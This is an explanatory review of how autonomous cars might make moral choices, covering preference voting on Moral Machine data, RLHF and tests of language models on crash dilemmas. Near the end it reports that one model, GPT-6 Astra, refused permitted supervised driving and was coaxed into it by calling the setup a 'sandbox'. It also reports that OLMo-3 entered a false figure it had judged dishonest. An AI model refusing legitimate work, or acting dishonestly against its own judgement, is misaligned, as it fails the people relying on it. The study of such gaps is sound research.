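The averaging step saves time, since a car cannot run more than a million separate models in a split second. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the average vector gives scores as close as possible to the average of the voters' own scores.

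### Three voters and the shared example

The Moral Machine's features count people who are certain to die, so the system as built cannot represent a 30% chance of death. A designer could adapt it by multiplying each person's risk by a harm weight and choosing the path with the lowest total. The table gives invented weights for three voters, followed by the weighted harm of each path:

| Voter | Pedestrian crossing illegally | Lawful road user | Passenger | Path A | Path B | Path C | Choice |
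|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.309 | 0.468 | 0.410 | A |
| Emil | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.369 | 0.468 | 0.420 | A |
| Farah | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.606 | 0.462 | 0.340 | C |
| **Average** | **0.7** | **1.0** | **0.8** | **0.428** | **0.466** | **0.390** | **C** |

With the average weights, path A scores 2 × 0.30 × 0.7 for the pedestrians plus 0.01 × 0.8 for the passenger, for a total of 0.428. Path C has the lowest total, so the car hits the barrier.

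Two of the three voters, Dana and Emil, would have braked in lane (path A), but they prefer it by only 0.101 and 0.051. Path C wins because Farah prefers it by 0.266. Averaging therefore takes account of how strongly people feel, which a simple ballot does not. This is an advantage only if the software can reliably measure strength of feeling from a few clicks.

The result also depends on fairly small differences in the weights. The car would brake in its lane if the average weight for the pedestrians fell below about 0.62, or if the passenger's rose above about 0.90. If everyone had the same weight, the car would minimise expected deaths and swerve towards the cyclist.

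### Why standard voting rules agree

Different ways of counting votes can produce different winners. Plurality counts first-place votes, the Borda count gives each option points based on its position in each voter's ranking, and Copeland's rule counts wins in head-to-head contests. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, under their model, all these rules choose the same option, the one with the highest average score.

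The proof treats the average vector as a whole electorate. Because the model adds noise to the scores, the same vector can produce any ranking of the options, some more often than others. If a ranking has a probability of 20%, the researchers treat it as the ranking of 20% of voters. These invented shares for the three paths have the property that the proof relies on:

| Ranking, best first | Share of voters | With C and A swapped | Share of voters |
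|---|---|---|---|
| C, A, B | 30% | A, C, B | 20% |
| C, B, A | 20% | A, B, C | 12% |
| B, C, A | 10% | B, A, C | 8% |

In every row, the ranking that puts C above A is more common than the one that swaps them and leaves B in place. The same is true of C and B. Any rule that treats all options alike, and never counts extra support against an option, must therefore place C first or tied for first. Here, 50% of voters rank C first. With two points for first place and one for second, C gets 130 Borda points per 100 voters, against 102 for A and 68 for B. Head to head, C also beats A by 60 to 40 and B by 70 to 30.

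The model also prevents a well-known problem with the Borda count. Suppose half the voters rank five options in the order x, u, v, y, w, and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. Option x wins. But if u and v are removed, y wins, even though neither u nor v would have won. This reversal would be troubling in a car because its planner generates a new set of paths at every time step. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that it cannot happen when their model is combined with the Borda count or Copeland's rule.

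These results apply to the electorate that the average vector generates, not to the people who voted. Dana, Emil and Farah would choose path A in an ordinary ballot. The theorem means that designers need not argue about voting rules once they have averaged the vectors, so the controversial decision is whether to average them.

### What the tests measured

Noothigattu and colleagues fitted their model to 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people, about 14 each. They compared the average vector with a fuller vote on 3,000 test dilemmas. For the fuller vote, they repeatedly picked a voter at random and drew a ranking from that voter's own model, then applied the Borda count to all the rankings. The two methods chose the same winner in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten.

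This shows that averaging loses little information compared with letting the individual models vote. Because both methods rely on the same fitted models, the comparison can't establish that the choices are right, or even that they are what the voters wanted. The researchers could not check the models against a real collective decision, since nobody knows what 1.3 million people would choose together.

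"A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making" reports a test of the learning step on simulated voters whose true preferences were known. With 20 voters, 10 features and 30 comparisons per voter, the learned vectors produced the right winner 84.3% of the time. Accuracy rose to 92.4% with 100 comparisons per voter, but fell to 74.6% with 20 features and 30 comparisons. The real system had 23 features and about 14 comparisons per voter, so a typical person's answers would fit many different vectors equally well.

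Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but expect much of the noise to cancel out across voters. Their simulations give this some support, since doubling the number of voters to 40 raised accuracy at 30 comparisons from 84.3% to 89.3%. However, averaging cancels out random mistakes, not a bias that many voters share. If the preference for high-status characters in the Moral Machine data is such a bias, averaging more decisions would measure it more precisely but not remove it.

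People's answers also change over time. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) cites a study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong in which 8 to 20% of participants reversed their view on whether to sacrifice some people to save others. At that rate, one to three of a typical voter's 14 answers would be different on another day. This matters less for the average than for any claim that a car's decisions reflect what a particular person wants.

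A less obvious problem is the assumption that the effects of features add up. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, tested this assumption on about 12.5 million Moral Machine decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. A model with one weight per character predicted 73.2% of the choices it had not been trained on. Adding penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally raised this to 76.3%, and a neural network, which can learn how features interact, reached 77.4%.

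The gap is small on average but large in some cases. In one dilemma, the car was heading for a pregnant woman who was crossing illegally, and swerving would hit a cat that was crossing legally. The woman was saved by 77.9% of people, but the model with the two penalties predicted 41.1%. A car that followed the model would have spared the cat, because the penalties for swerving and for illegality together outweighed the difference in value between the woman and the cat. People seem to treat a choice between a human and an animal as a special case in which traffic signals hardly matter. When Agrawal and colleagues added terms for this and five other types of dilemma, such as young against old, accuracy rose to 77.1%.

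The voting method may work better with a smaller and better-informed group. Some of the same researchers helped a Pittsburgh charity, 412 Food Rescue, use the method to decide which organisations should receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted roughly 90% of their choices. But these voters knew the problem from experience, and almost nobody has had to choose whom a car should hit.

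### Pooling information across voters

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to learn more about a person's preferences from a few answers. The model assumes that members of a group, such as a country, have preference vectors that vary around a shared group norm. It estimates the norm and all the individual vectors together, so each person's answers also help to estimate everyone else's preferences.

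As a simplified example, suppose the group norm for the weight on youth is 1.0, while one member's eight answers, taken alone, give an estimate of 3.0. Suppose also that true weights across the group have a variance of 1, and that an estimate from eight answers has an error variance of 4. The group norm is then four times as informative as the individual estimate, so the best guess for that member's weight is (4 × 1.0 + 3.0) / 5 = 1.4. As the member answers more questions, the best guess moves closer to the estimate from their own answers.

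The model also learns which weights are correlated across people. If people who strongly favour babies usually favour pregnant women too, a person's answer about a baby helps predict their answer about a pregnant woman. To make such patterns easier to find, Kim and colleagues describe the characters by 18 broader features, such as being female, elderly or a doctor.

The researchers drew samples from 10,000 visitors, trained the pooled model on the first eight decisions of each person in a sample, and used it to predict the other five. They compared it with two models that gave everyone the same weights and one that treated each person separately. The pooled model became steadily more accurate as the sample grew from 4 people to 128, and it beat all three alternatives. The model that treated people separately did not improve, because it did not use one person's decisions to predict another's.

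Response times provide a further check on Kim and colleagues' model. In a sample of 1,727 Americans, people took longer over the dilemmas where the model's predictions were less certain. The model had not used response times, so this suggests that it had partly captured which choices people find difficult.

Pooling probably improves predictions about individuals more than the car's final weights. It pulls unusual estimates towards the group norm from both sides, so the average may barely change. It also makes people with rare views look more conventional than they are, especially if they have answered few questions. This is a disadvantage for any system meant to represent minorities.

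### How averaging treats a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined how averaging preferences affects a minority even when the software knows everyone's preferences exactly. They imagined a population of two groups, each with a single preference vector, and counted only cases in which the groups prefer different options. A minority that makes up 30% of the population might expect to get its way in 30% of these cases.

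A preference vector can be drawn as an arrow. Only its direction affects the choice, because doubling every weight leaves the ranking of options unchanged. The more two groups disagree, the wider the angle between their arrows. If all arrows have the same length and every direction of dispute is equally likely, then:

minority's share of disputed cases = angle from the majority's arrow to the average / angle between the two groups' arrows

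For a 30% minority, this gives:

| Angle between the groups | Pairs of options they disagree about | Angle from the majority to the average | Disputed cases the minority wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 8.9° | 30% |
| 90° | 50% | 23.2° | 26% |
| 150° | 83% | 18.8° | 13% |

The minority does worse as disagreement grows because much of its arrow then points against the majority's. That part shortens the average arrow without turning it, which doesn't change the choices. If the groups were exactly opposed, the rule would never choose what the minority prefers.

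Feffer and colleagues say they chose two uniform groups to make the problem easy to see, and that it would persist with more varied groups. Its size in practice is less certain. Preferences in the Moral Machine differed little between demographic groups, so the angles between their arrows are probably narrow, and averaging would give each group almost proportional influence. People who reject the common view altogether are the most likely to get less than their share. In the actual system, people who answer more consistently also get larger weights, so their arrows are longer and pull the average further in their direction.

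Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If Dana wanted the car to brake in its lane, she could report a weight of 0.2 for the pedestrians instead of her true 0.5. The average would fall from 0.7 to 0.6, path A would score 0.368 against 0.380 for path C, and the car would brake in its lane.

When whole groups misreport their preferences, the majority has the advantage. Suppose the 30% minority's preference vector is at 90 degrees to the majority's. The majority can report a vector tilted about 25 degrees away from the minority, so that the average points exactly in the majority's true direction. The minority then wins no disputed cases, and no other report would help it. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever the two sides reach a stable outcome. If the groups are more than about 155 degrees apart, there is no stable outcome, because one side or the other always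 has a reason to change its report.

They argue that this requires no conspiracy if people know the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average. That seems to overestimate voters' mathematical ability, and a single person among a million has little to gain from working it out. The risk is more serious if a manufacturer or campaign group tells its supporters how to answer. Choices between pairs are also harder to manipulate precisely than the vectors in this analysis.

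### Other ways to combine preferences

One alternative is to take the median of each weight instead of the average. For Dana, Emil and Farah, the medians are 0.6 for the pedestrians, 1.0 for lawful road users and 0.9 for the passenger, so the car brakes in its lane. Dana's exaggeration no longer matters, because the median for the pedestrians stays at 0.6 whether she reports 0.5 or 0.2. But when Feffer and colleagues applied the median to their two groups, the majority won every dispute even though everybody was honest. The median stops individuals from gaining by exaggerating, but groups can still manipulate it, and it makes the problem of representation worse.

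Medians can also produce weights that are inconsistent with each other. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) confirms that median rules resist manipulation when the questions are independent. It also proves that, for linked questions, no rule can resist manipulation while accepting any consistent set of answers, always giving consistent results, and treating voters and questions even-handedly. A survey that asked for ratios would have linked questions. If a child counts twice as much as an adult, and an adult twice as much as an elderly person, then a child must count four times as much as an elderly person.

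Random dictatorship avoids both exaggeration and under-representation. The designers pick one person at random and use that person's preferences for everybody. Nobody gains by lying, and a 30% minority has a 30% chance of setting the rule. For the three voters, the car would have a two in three chance of braking in its lane and a one in three chance of hitting the barrier. But one stranger's opinion alone would decide who lives, and few people would accept that even if the draw were fair.

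*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023) divides decisions among groups of voters without leaving the outcome to chance. If 51% of voters always agree with one another, ordinary voting lets them make every decision. Under a proportional rule, a group with 20% of the votes should get its way about 20% of the time. One such rule assigns each decision a load, divides it among the voters who supported that decision, and tries to keep any voter's total load from growing too large. Groups that have lost recently therefore become more likely to win the next vote.

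The researchers tested this on Moral Machine data by fitting a separate model, with its own weights, to each of 197 countries and having the models vote on 100 dilemmas chosen to produce disagreement. The proportional rules spread satisfaction much more equally across countries than a single model trained on everyone's answers. The single model was trained on the same number of answers from each country, but it still chose the same option as an ordinary vote in 84% of dilemmas, evidently because it had learned to follow the most common view instead of blending them all.

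Proportional rules make sense for a long series of decisions but are an odd way to handle crashes. Two identical crashes could end differently because a different group was due to win, and a pedestrian who died for that reason would gain nothing from the fairness of the series. Such a rule would be more reasonable for a regulator's list of separate policy questions. Chandak and colleagues also note that no proportional rule is completely safe from strategic voting, and they do not regard their small experiment as a reason to automate moral decisions.

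A different approach gives minorities a veto. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) look for the policies society could consent to rather than a single winner. Under their basic rule, a group of 30% of voters can block a policy if all its members disapprove of it and it is among the 30% of options they agree are worst. This protects a united minority, but it can let through a policy that most people dislike. In all 60 of their simulated votes using weights from the Moral Machine, the rule accepted at least one policy that fewer than half the voters approved of.

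A revised rule also requires majority approval and lets minorities block somewhat more. A 30% minority can be sure of blocking up to 0.3 / 0.7, or about 43%, of the options. Each of the 60 votes contained at least one policy that all 137 simulated voters approved, which suggests that compromise may be easier over general policies than over single crashes. However, Dong and colleagues had to generate the approvals from the learned weights, because the website never asked visitors what they would find acceptable. They also assume that voters are honest, and somebody still has to choose among the remaining policies.

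Feffer and colleagues doubt that a better formula can reconcile people who hold conflicting values, and recommend discussion alongside voting. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a study of how people would allocate donor kidneys, reaches a similar conclusion. Interviews revealed reasoning that surveys often miss, and the study suggests combining them with citizens' assemblies. Discussion could reveal why people chose as they did, which the Moral Machine did not record. But discussion is slow and expensive, and a group that still disagrees afterward will need a voting rule.

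### From what people prefer to what is right

Even a perfectly fair vote would establish only what people prefer. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) argue in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* that no such fact can show what a car ought to do. Philosophers call this kind of inference the naturalistic fallacy. The paper illustrates it with the argument that dishonesty is ethical because few people are honest. The premise only describes how people behave, so a conclusion about right and wrong cannot follow from it.

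A defender of voting could supply the missing moral premise. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an earlier statement of the argument, considers the premise that "machines ought to have our values". Kim, Donaldson and Hooker reject a premise of this kind because people's values are often bad. Most people cheat a little, and whole societies have accepted slavery. They also cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and soon repeated racist and misogynistic remarks.

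Designers can keep such attitudes out of the data, as the Moral Machine team did by not showing race. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker reply that leaving out race is itself an ethical choice. It makes the data a less accurate record of what people value, and it does not justify the preferences that remain. The same objection applies to a designer who deletes the weights for gender and social status. Noothigattu and colleagues concede that the choice of features is open to dispute, and ask whether gender and profession should affect who lives and dies.

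Kim, Donaldson and Hooker would start from principles and use observation only to apply them. One of their principles forbids an action if the agent must believe it will interfere with someone else's legitimate plans, such as staying alive. In their example, a pedestrian runs in front of a car that another vehicle is following closely. Braking might cause a rear-end collision, but failing to brake is certain to kill or seriously injure the pedestrian, so the car must brake regardless of drivers' opinions.

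The method is clear when one option is certain to cause serious harm, but less helpful when the outcome of every option is uncertain. In the shared example, everyone has some chance of surviving on every path, so the principle, read literally, rules out none of them, not even the one with a 45% risk to the cyclist. The car would then follow another of their principles, which requires it to maximise expected well-being. If that means minimising expected deaths, the car swerves towards the cyclist, which many people who believe in duties would reject.

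Noothigattu and colleagues base their defence on this kind of disagreement. Philosophers have debated ethical principles for centuries without producing a formal statement that everyone accepts, and a car needs an answer now. Until such a statement exists, they propose using an approximation that society can agree on. They would add ethical and legal principles as these become available, and the vote would decide only the cases that the principles leave open. They also hope that combining many opinions will cancel out individuals' moral mistakes. They call the system's decisions "credible", a more modest claim than "right".

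The lack of an agreed principle does not make majority opinion a reliable guide to ethics, so the objection succeeds against anyone who treats the average vector as a discovery about what is right. Voting is better defended as a fair way to settle a disagreement. Someone could hold that people exposed to a risk should have an equal say in how cars distribute it. That is a moral premise, so the argument no longer derives a duty from facts alone, and it is far easier to accept than the idea that machines should copy whatever people value. But the existing system does not meet this standard, because the voters selected themselves and many of the people who would share the road with these cars never took part.

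## Training on human feedback and using language models

The voting system turns people's choices into a list of weights that anyone can read. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training chatbots, starts from the same kind of choices but stores the result in neural networks. It has three steps:

1. People compare two possible behaviours and pick the better one.
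2. A neural network called the reward model learns to score behaviours so that the preferred ones get higher scores.
3. A second network, which chooses the actions, practises on many scenarios, and training makes its high-scoring actions more likely.

The second step usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

R_A and R_B are the scores of the two behaviours. If raters preferred path C to path A in 73 out of 100 comparisons of the shared example, the reward model would learn to score C about 1 point higher, because a difference of 1 means a 73% chance that raters prefer C. Noothigattu and colleagues used almost the same formula, with a slightly different curve. Unlike a simple list of weights, a reward model can learn how features interact, but nobody can look up how much weight it gives a passenger relative to a pedestrian.

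### The Ethical Decision Head

In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to crashes. Their software takes over only when braking cannot prevent a collision, and chooses whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. They built a utilitarian version, in which the correct action is the one with the fewest pedestrian casualties, and a Kantian version, in which it is always to stay on course. The Kantian rule rests on the view that swerving into someone uses that person merely as a means.

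In the shared example, the Kantian version would stay in its lane (path A). The utilitarian rule would favour path C if the cyclist is classed as a pedestrian, because the rule does not count the passenger's risk.

The researchers wrote 200 crash scenarios and used 160 for training and 40 for testing. Each scenario is a list of 40 numbers, such as the car's speed and the number of pedestrians on each path. The numbers match information available in the driving simulator CARLA, but the agent did not drive there. It made one choice per scenario. Two people from a college population gave the human feedback. Neither had studied ethical theory.

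After training with this feedback, the utilitarian agent chose the correct action in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). When the researchers removed the feedback and trained the agent on a fixed reward, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%. The Kantian agent learned to stay on course every time. The researchers acknowledge that this shows only that the training software worked, since an agent that ignored the scenario would do equally well.

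Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice over saving the most lives, and that the agent learned this preference faithfully. They think RLHF teaches machines ethics "as humans live it". They accept that two people cannot represent people in general, but their results do not clearly support their conclusion even for these two raters.

The agent never swerved left, although that was the correct action in half of the 200 scenarios. Neither a preference for self-sacrifice nor a reluctance to swerve explains why a car would swerve right but never left. A car that sacrificed its passenger to save pedestrians would also often match the utilitarian answer, which counts only pedestrians. The researchers say that the reward model overfitted to noise in the human preferences, which suggests that it did not learn those preferences faithfully. The experiment shows that this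 feedback made training worse, but it reveals little about what the raters valued.

### Putting the dilemmas to language models

Other researchers have tested existing language models on Moral Machine dilemmas. A program describes the two possible outcomes of a crash in text, and the model chooses one. The researchers then calculate the model's nine AMCEs from thousands of these choices, the same way as for human visitors.

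The largest such comparison is by Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*. It covers 75 model configurations, from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Some are the same model with extended reasoning switched on or off. Standard models answered 10,000 dilemmas, and reasoning models, which take longer, answered 5,000. Takemoto then measured how far each model was from the human average:

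D = √Σ (model's AMCE − human AMCE)²

The sum runs over the nine attributes. If a model matched people on eight attributes but ignored age, where the human figure is 0.49, its distance would be 0.49. A model that matched people on the same eight but almost always spared the young, with an AMCE of 0.98 for age, would have the same distance. Under this measure, ignoring age and doubling its importance therefore count as equally large errors.

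Larger models' preferences were generally closer to people's. The fitted power law was D ∝ S^−0.10, where D is the distance from human preferences and S is the number of parameters. Under this fit, making a model ten times larger reduces the distance by about 21%, and halving the distance takes a model roughly 1,000 times larger. Extended reasoning also brought models, especially small ones, closer to human preferences.

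The trend is clear, but the exact curve is less certain. A power law in model size explained 50% of the variation, and a logarithmic curve explained 47%. For proprietary models, Takemoto had to use published estimates of size. Newer models were no closer to people's preferences once size was taken into account, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so a change over time would be hard to detect.

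### How instructions change the answers

A model's answers also depend on who it is told to be. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, tested three models that are now old: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They began each prompt with a persona, such as "You are a conservative person", and told the model to mirror its knowledge and abilities. The 14 personas formed seven opposing pairs, covering age, education, gender, income, politics, religion and culture. The researchers compared the two sets of answers in each pair using the same distance formula.

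Changing the persona's politics affected GPT-4o's answers most. Its conservative and progressive personas were 0.48 apart, although conservative and progressive visitors to the Moral Machine gave similar answers. Much of the difference concerned social status, as the conservative persona favoured people of high status and the progressive one reversed that preference. Politics also had a large effect on the other two models, but Llama 2 gave a usable answer to only 7% of the dilemmas as a conservative and 6% as a very religious person, so its results for those personas are weak evidence.

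Some of this shift comes from the prompt, because an instruction to answer as a conservative invites a stereotype. Kim and colleagues also tried only one wording for each persona. The result is still a reason for caution about replacing a public vote with simulated voters, because GPT-4o would have produced an electorate far more divided by politics than the real one.

Instructions can change ordinary driving decisions too. *CARE-Drive* (2026) tested whether a vision-language model, which takes images and text, would overtake a cyclist. Without guidance, the model stayed behind the cyclist in all 30 runs. When the prompt included human reasons for and against overtaking, the model's choices moved towards overtaking, which experts had recommended. A car built this way would rely on a few sentences of instructions to make judgements that other designs encode as a constraint or a weight.

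### Training a model on a moral theory

Researchers can also build a preference into the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen examples. Lu and colleagues did this with GPT-4o after finding that instructions alone did not make its choices in economic games respond consistently to incentives. They made a "rational" version that chooses based only on its own payoff, and a "moral" version that gives half the weight to a Kantian criterion, the payoff it would get if the other player acted as it does.

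One of their sample games shows the difference, if both players are assumed to choose at once. Each gets 81 if both cooperate and 38 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 34 and the other gets 90. Suppose the model expects the other player to cooperate 30% of the time:

| | Own expected payoff | Payoff if both do the same | Moral score, half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 48.1 | 81 | 64.6 |
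| Do not cooperate | 53.6 | 38 | 45.8 |

The rational version compares the entries in the first column and does not cooperate, while the moral version compares those in the last column and cooperates. The researchers trained each version on 400 solved games of this kind, in which one player moves first. None of the games involved cars.

They then gave both versions the questions from Bonnefon and colleagues that the original GPT-4o had answered. All three models said every time that the car should sacrifice one passenger to save ten pedestrians. The versions differed more on which car they would buy, on a scale from 0 to 100:

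| Car and passenger | Original GPT-4o | Rational version | Moral version | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimises deaths, riding with family | 66 | 20 | 66 | 27 |
| Minimises deaths, riding with a coworker | 71 | 88 | 67 | 37 |
| Protects passengers, riding with family | 14 | 0 | 7 | 46 |
| Protects passengers, riding with a coworker | 21 | 1 | 2 | 41 |

Lu and colleagues read the table as evidence that the training carried over from games to moral questions. The moral version treats family and coworkers alike, as a Kantian should, and the rational version becomes much less willing to buy a harm-minimising car when a relative is on board. But a self-interested buyer would then want the protective car, which the rational version scored at 0. Its score of 20 is also an average of inconsistent answers, with the spread one would expect if it answered 100 in a fifth of the sessions and 0 in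 the rest. Fine-tuning on games clearly changed the model, but did not make it consistently self-interested.

### Retrieving Confucian driving cases

Retrieval gives a language model relevant examples when it makes a decision, without retraining it. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (Bi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes CPW-Drive, a system that uses retrieval to bring Confucian values into driving. A language model extracted keywords from 131 Confucian classics, and the researchers reduced the keywords to ten principles, including benevolence, propriety, moderation and trustworthiness.

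While driving, the car retrieves past driving cases, not passages from the classics. Each of the 135 cases describes a traffic scene, the principles that apply, the reasoning and the action taken. A language model drafted these descriptions, and one of the researchers, who has a doctorate in Chinese philosophy, corrected them. At each step, the system finds the three cases whose vehicles are arranged most like those around the car, both now and one second ahead. A language model then uses these cases and the current scene to choose whether to change lanes left or right, speed up, slow down or carry on.

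The researchers tested CPW-Drive on a simulated highway, with 200 runs at each of three levels of traffic. A run succeeded if the car completed 30 decisions without a collision:

| Version | Lightest traffic | Middle | Heaviest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPW-Drive | 93.0% | 86.0% | 72.0% |
| Same scenes, no Confucian principles | 85.5% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| General safety rules instead of the principles | 88.0% | 72.0% | 44.0% |
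| No Confucian principles, with an instruction to drive conservatively | 93.0% | 76.0% | 55.0% |
| No retrieved cases | 84.0% | 70.0% | 57.0% |
| Best rival system | 85.0% | 63.5% | 47.0% |

CPW-Drive beat the best rival by 25 percentage points in the heaviest traffic, but most of that lead did not come from its Confucian principles. Without them, the system still succeeded in 67% of runs, and with 200 runs per version, the 5-point gap could be due to chance. The gaps in lighter traffic are more convincing. The principles also made the car slower relative to the surrounding traffic, which probably prevented some crashes. But caution alone doesn't explain the results, because the version instructed to drive conservatively was much slower still and crashed more often in the two heavier traffic settings.

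Bi and colleagues also used an existing scoring tool to check whether 40 of the system's decisions reflected Confucian values. The average score was 4.4 out of 5. This is weak evidence that the driving itself was Confucian, because the tool scored the written reasoning as well as the action, and the prompt had asked for reasoning that included philosophical wisdom. In one example, the car stays in its lane 43 metres behind another vehicle, and six virtues are cited in the explanation.

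None of the tests involved a dilemma. In the shared example, benevolence could support protecting any of the four people, and the system has no ranking of its principles that would determine whom to protect.

### Whether a dilemma can be a benchmark

Several of these studies score a machine by how well its answers match a reference. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, argues that moral dilemmas cannot support such a score because they have no clear solution by design. A benchmark consists of a dataset and a measure of success. An image-recognition benchmark can measure success because a photograph of an apple, for example, has a correct label.

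Philosophers compare dilemmas to explain people's judgements. Foot's tram case, for example, was part of an argument about abortion. If you judge two cases differently, a certain principle may explain why, but that does not make either judgement correct.

LaCroix goes too far in saying that dilemmas have no right answer, because a question can be very hard and still have one. Some Moral Machine cases are easy, such as the choice between a pregnant woman and a cat. But a benchmark needs answers that its users already accept, and people disagree about most of the cases that matter. LaCroix allows that dilemmas could test a machine if philosophers had established the correct moral theory. The Ethical Decision Head's score of 90.3% is conditional in the same way, because it measures how well the agent follows a rule about casualties, not whether the rule is right.

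Someone who believes there are no moral facts could reply that public acceptance is the best available measure. LaCroix accepts this but considers it beside the point, because researchers often present a measure of opinion as a measure of ethics. A manufacturer could then advertise a car as ethical because its decisions match survey responses.

Takemoto's reason for using the crowd's preferences partly meets this objection. Takemoto argues that these dilemmas have no objectively correct answer and several reasonable views coexist, so it makes sense to record how strongly people weigh each attribute without labelling any answer correct. The paper also says that its distance is measured from the Moral Machine's aggregate preferences, not from a universal moral standard.

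However, an average does not preserve those different views, as the figure for age showed. Takemoto also recommends larger models where ethical failures would have serious consequences, thereby treating closeness to the average as a sign of better judgement.

Closeness to the Moral Machine's averages can be a sign of worse judgement in a language model. A model that ignored gender and social status, as most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted, would be further from those averages than one that copied them. Closeness measures how well a model reproduces answers to a particular set of forced choices. This helps predict public reactions, but a regulator should not accept it as proof that a car will behave well.

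### From answering questions to driving

A model's answers may also be a poor guide to what it does when it controls something. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that answering a questionnaire differs from acting as an agent in what the model receives, what it can do, how its surroundings respond and how it processes information. For example, a model answering a written dilemma reads that two pedestrians are crossing against the signal and chooses between two given options, while a model driving a car has to work out the situation and its options from camera images that change as the car moves. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their case preliminary because whether answers predict behaviour is an empirical question.

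*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested part of that question on small open models. Each model judged what a person in a story should do, then separately chose an action as that person. In one story, a hospital administrator can protect three jobs by reporting a false waiting time. One model, OLMo-3, judged that the administrator should report the true figure, but entered the false one in 20 of 32 attempts. It acted against its judgement in about a fifth of the scenarios that passed the study's screening, and did so less often when the story contained no pressure.

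Three of the five models tested showed no such gap. Two models built on the same underlying network differed, which suggests that the later stages of training matter. The models chose actions from a written list, so the study may understate the gap for a machine in the physical world. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that the gap widens sharply when models act autonomously.

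*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on driving. It tested four general-purpose models by letting them steer a real Toyota Corolla around a 127-metre course of cones in a car park, with a human driver ready to brake. Each model had up to three attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished on its second attempt in nearly five minutes, while a person would need well under one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got 45% of the way around, and the other two models failed at the first corner. Both described their mistakes accurately afterwards but drove little better on the next attempt.

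Some failures were refusals unrelated to skill. During development, GPT-6 Astra often refused to drive when the software reported that the vehicle was real, and assurances about the safety driver only made it refuse sooner. It agreed to drive after the researchers removed most reminders of the physical stakes and named the software a "sandbox". A survey of its views on crashes would not have predicted this. The ranking of the four models is uncertain because each had only one series of attempts, but the refusals show that the way a task is described can greatly affect whether a model will do it.

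Speed is a more basic obstacle. GPT-6 Astra typically took 4.9 seconds to issue a new command, and Claude Fable 5.1 took 22.2 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 68 metres in 4.9 seconds, so the crash in the shared example would be over before either model answered. A designer using such a model's moral judgement would have to consult the model beforehand and build its answers into a faster planner as constraints, weights or training examples.

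## Handling moral judgements that differ between cultures

Moral weights that suit one country may not suit another, yet a manufacturer may want to sell the same car in both. The Moral Machine offers the broadest evidence on how far countries disagree. The website worked out each visitor's country from their internet address, so responses can be compared by country.

### How the researchers grouped countries

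Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries and territories with at least 100 respondents. The smallest sample was 101 people and the largest 448,125. They calculated nine AMCEs for each country and then grouped the countries in three steps:

1. They standardised each AMCE by subtracting the average across countries and dividing by the standard deviation.
2. They measured the distance between two countries as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their nine standardised scores.
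3. They started with 130 groups of one country each and kept merging groups, each time choosing the merger that added least to the variation within groups.

The result is a tree with three main branches. The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin American countries, France and some places with French influence.

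The clusters stayed nearly the same when the researchers used only answers from people who looked at the pictures without opening the text, so language does not explain them. The researchers also divided the tree into nine branches and compared these with the nine cultural groups on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which classifies countries by their values. About 59% of the countries belonged to the most common cultural group in their branch, far more than in 1,000 random groupings.

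The division into exactly three clusters is less secure. Awad and colleagues tested four clustering methods on two measures of fit. For small numbers of clusters, one rival beat their chosen method on one measure, and a different rival beat it on the other. Standardising also gives every preference equal influence on the clusters, however little it varies. The preference for staying on course ranged only from about 0 to 0.09, but it counted as much as the preference for humans over pets, which ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7.

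### Differences of strength

The table gives the approximate range of each AMCE across countries and the main contrast between the clusters:

| Preference for sparing | Range across countries | Contrast between clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.3 to 0.7 | Weakest in the Southern cluster |
| More lives over fewer | 0.4 to 0.6 | Not among the main contrasts |
| The young over the old | 0.4 to 0.6 | Weakest in the Eastern, strongest in the Southern |
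| People crossing legally | 0.25 to 0.45 | Similar in all three |
| People of higher status | 0.2 to 0.5 | Weakest in the Eastern, strongest in the Southern |
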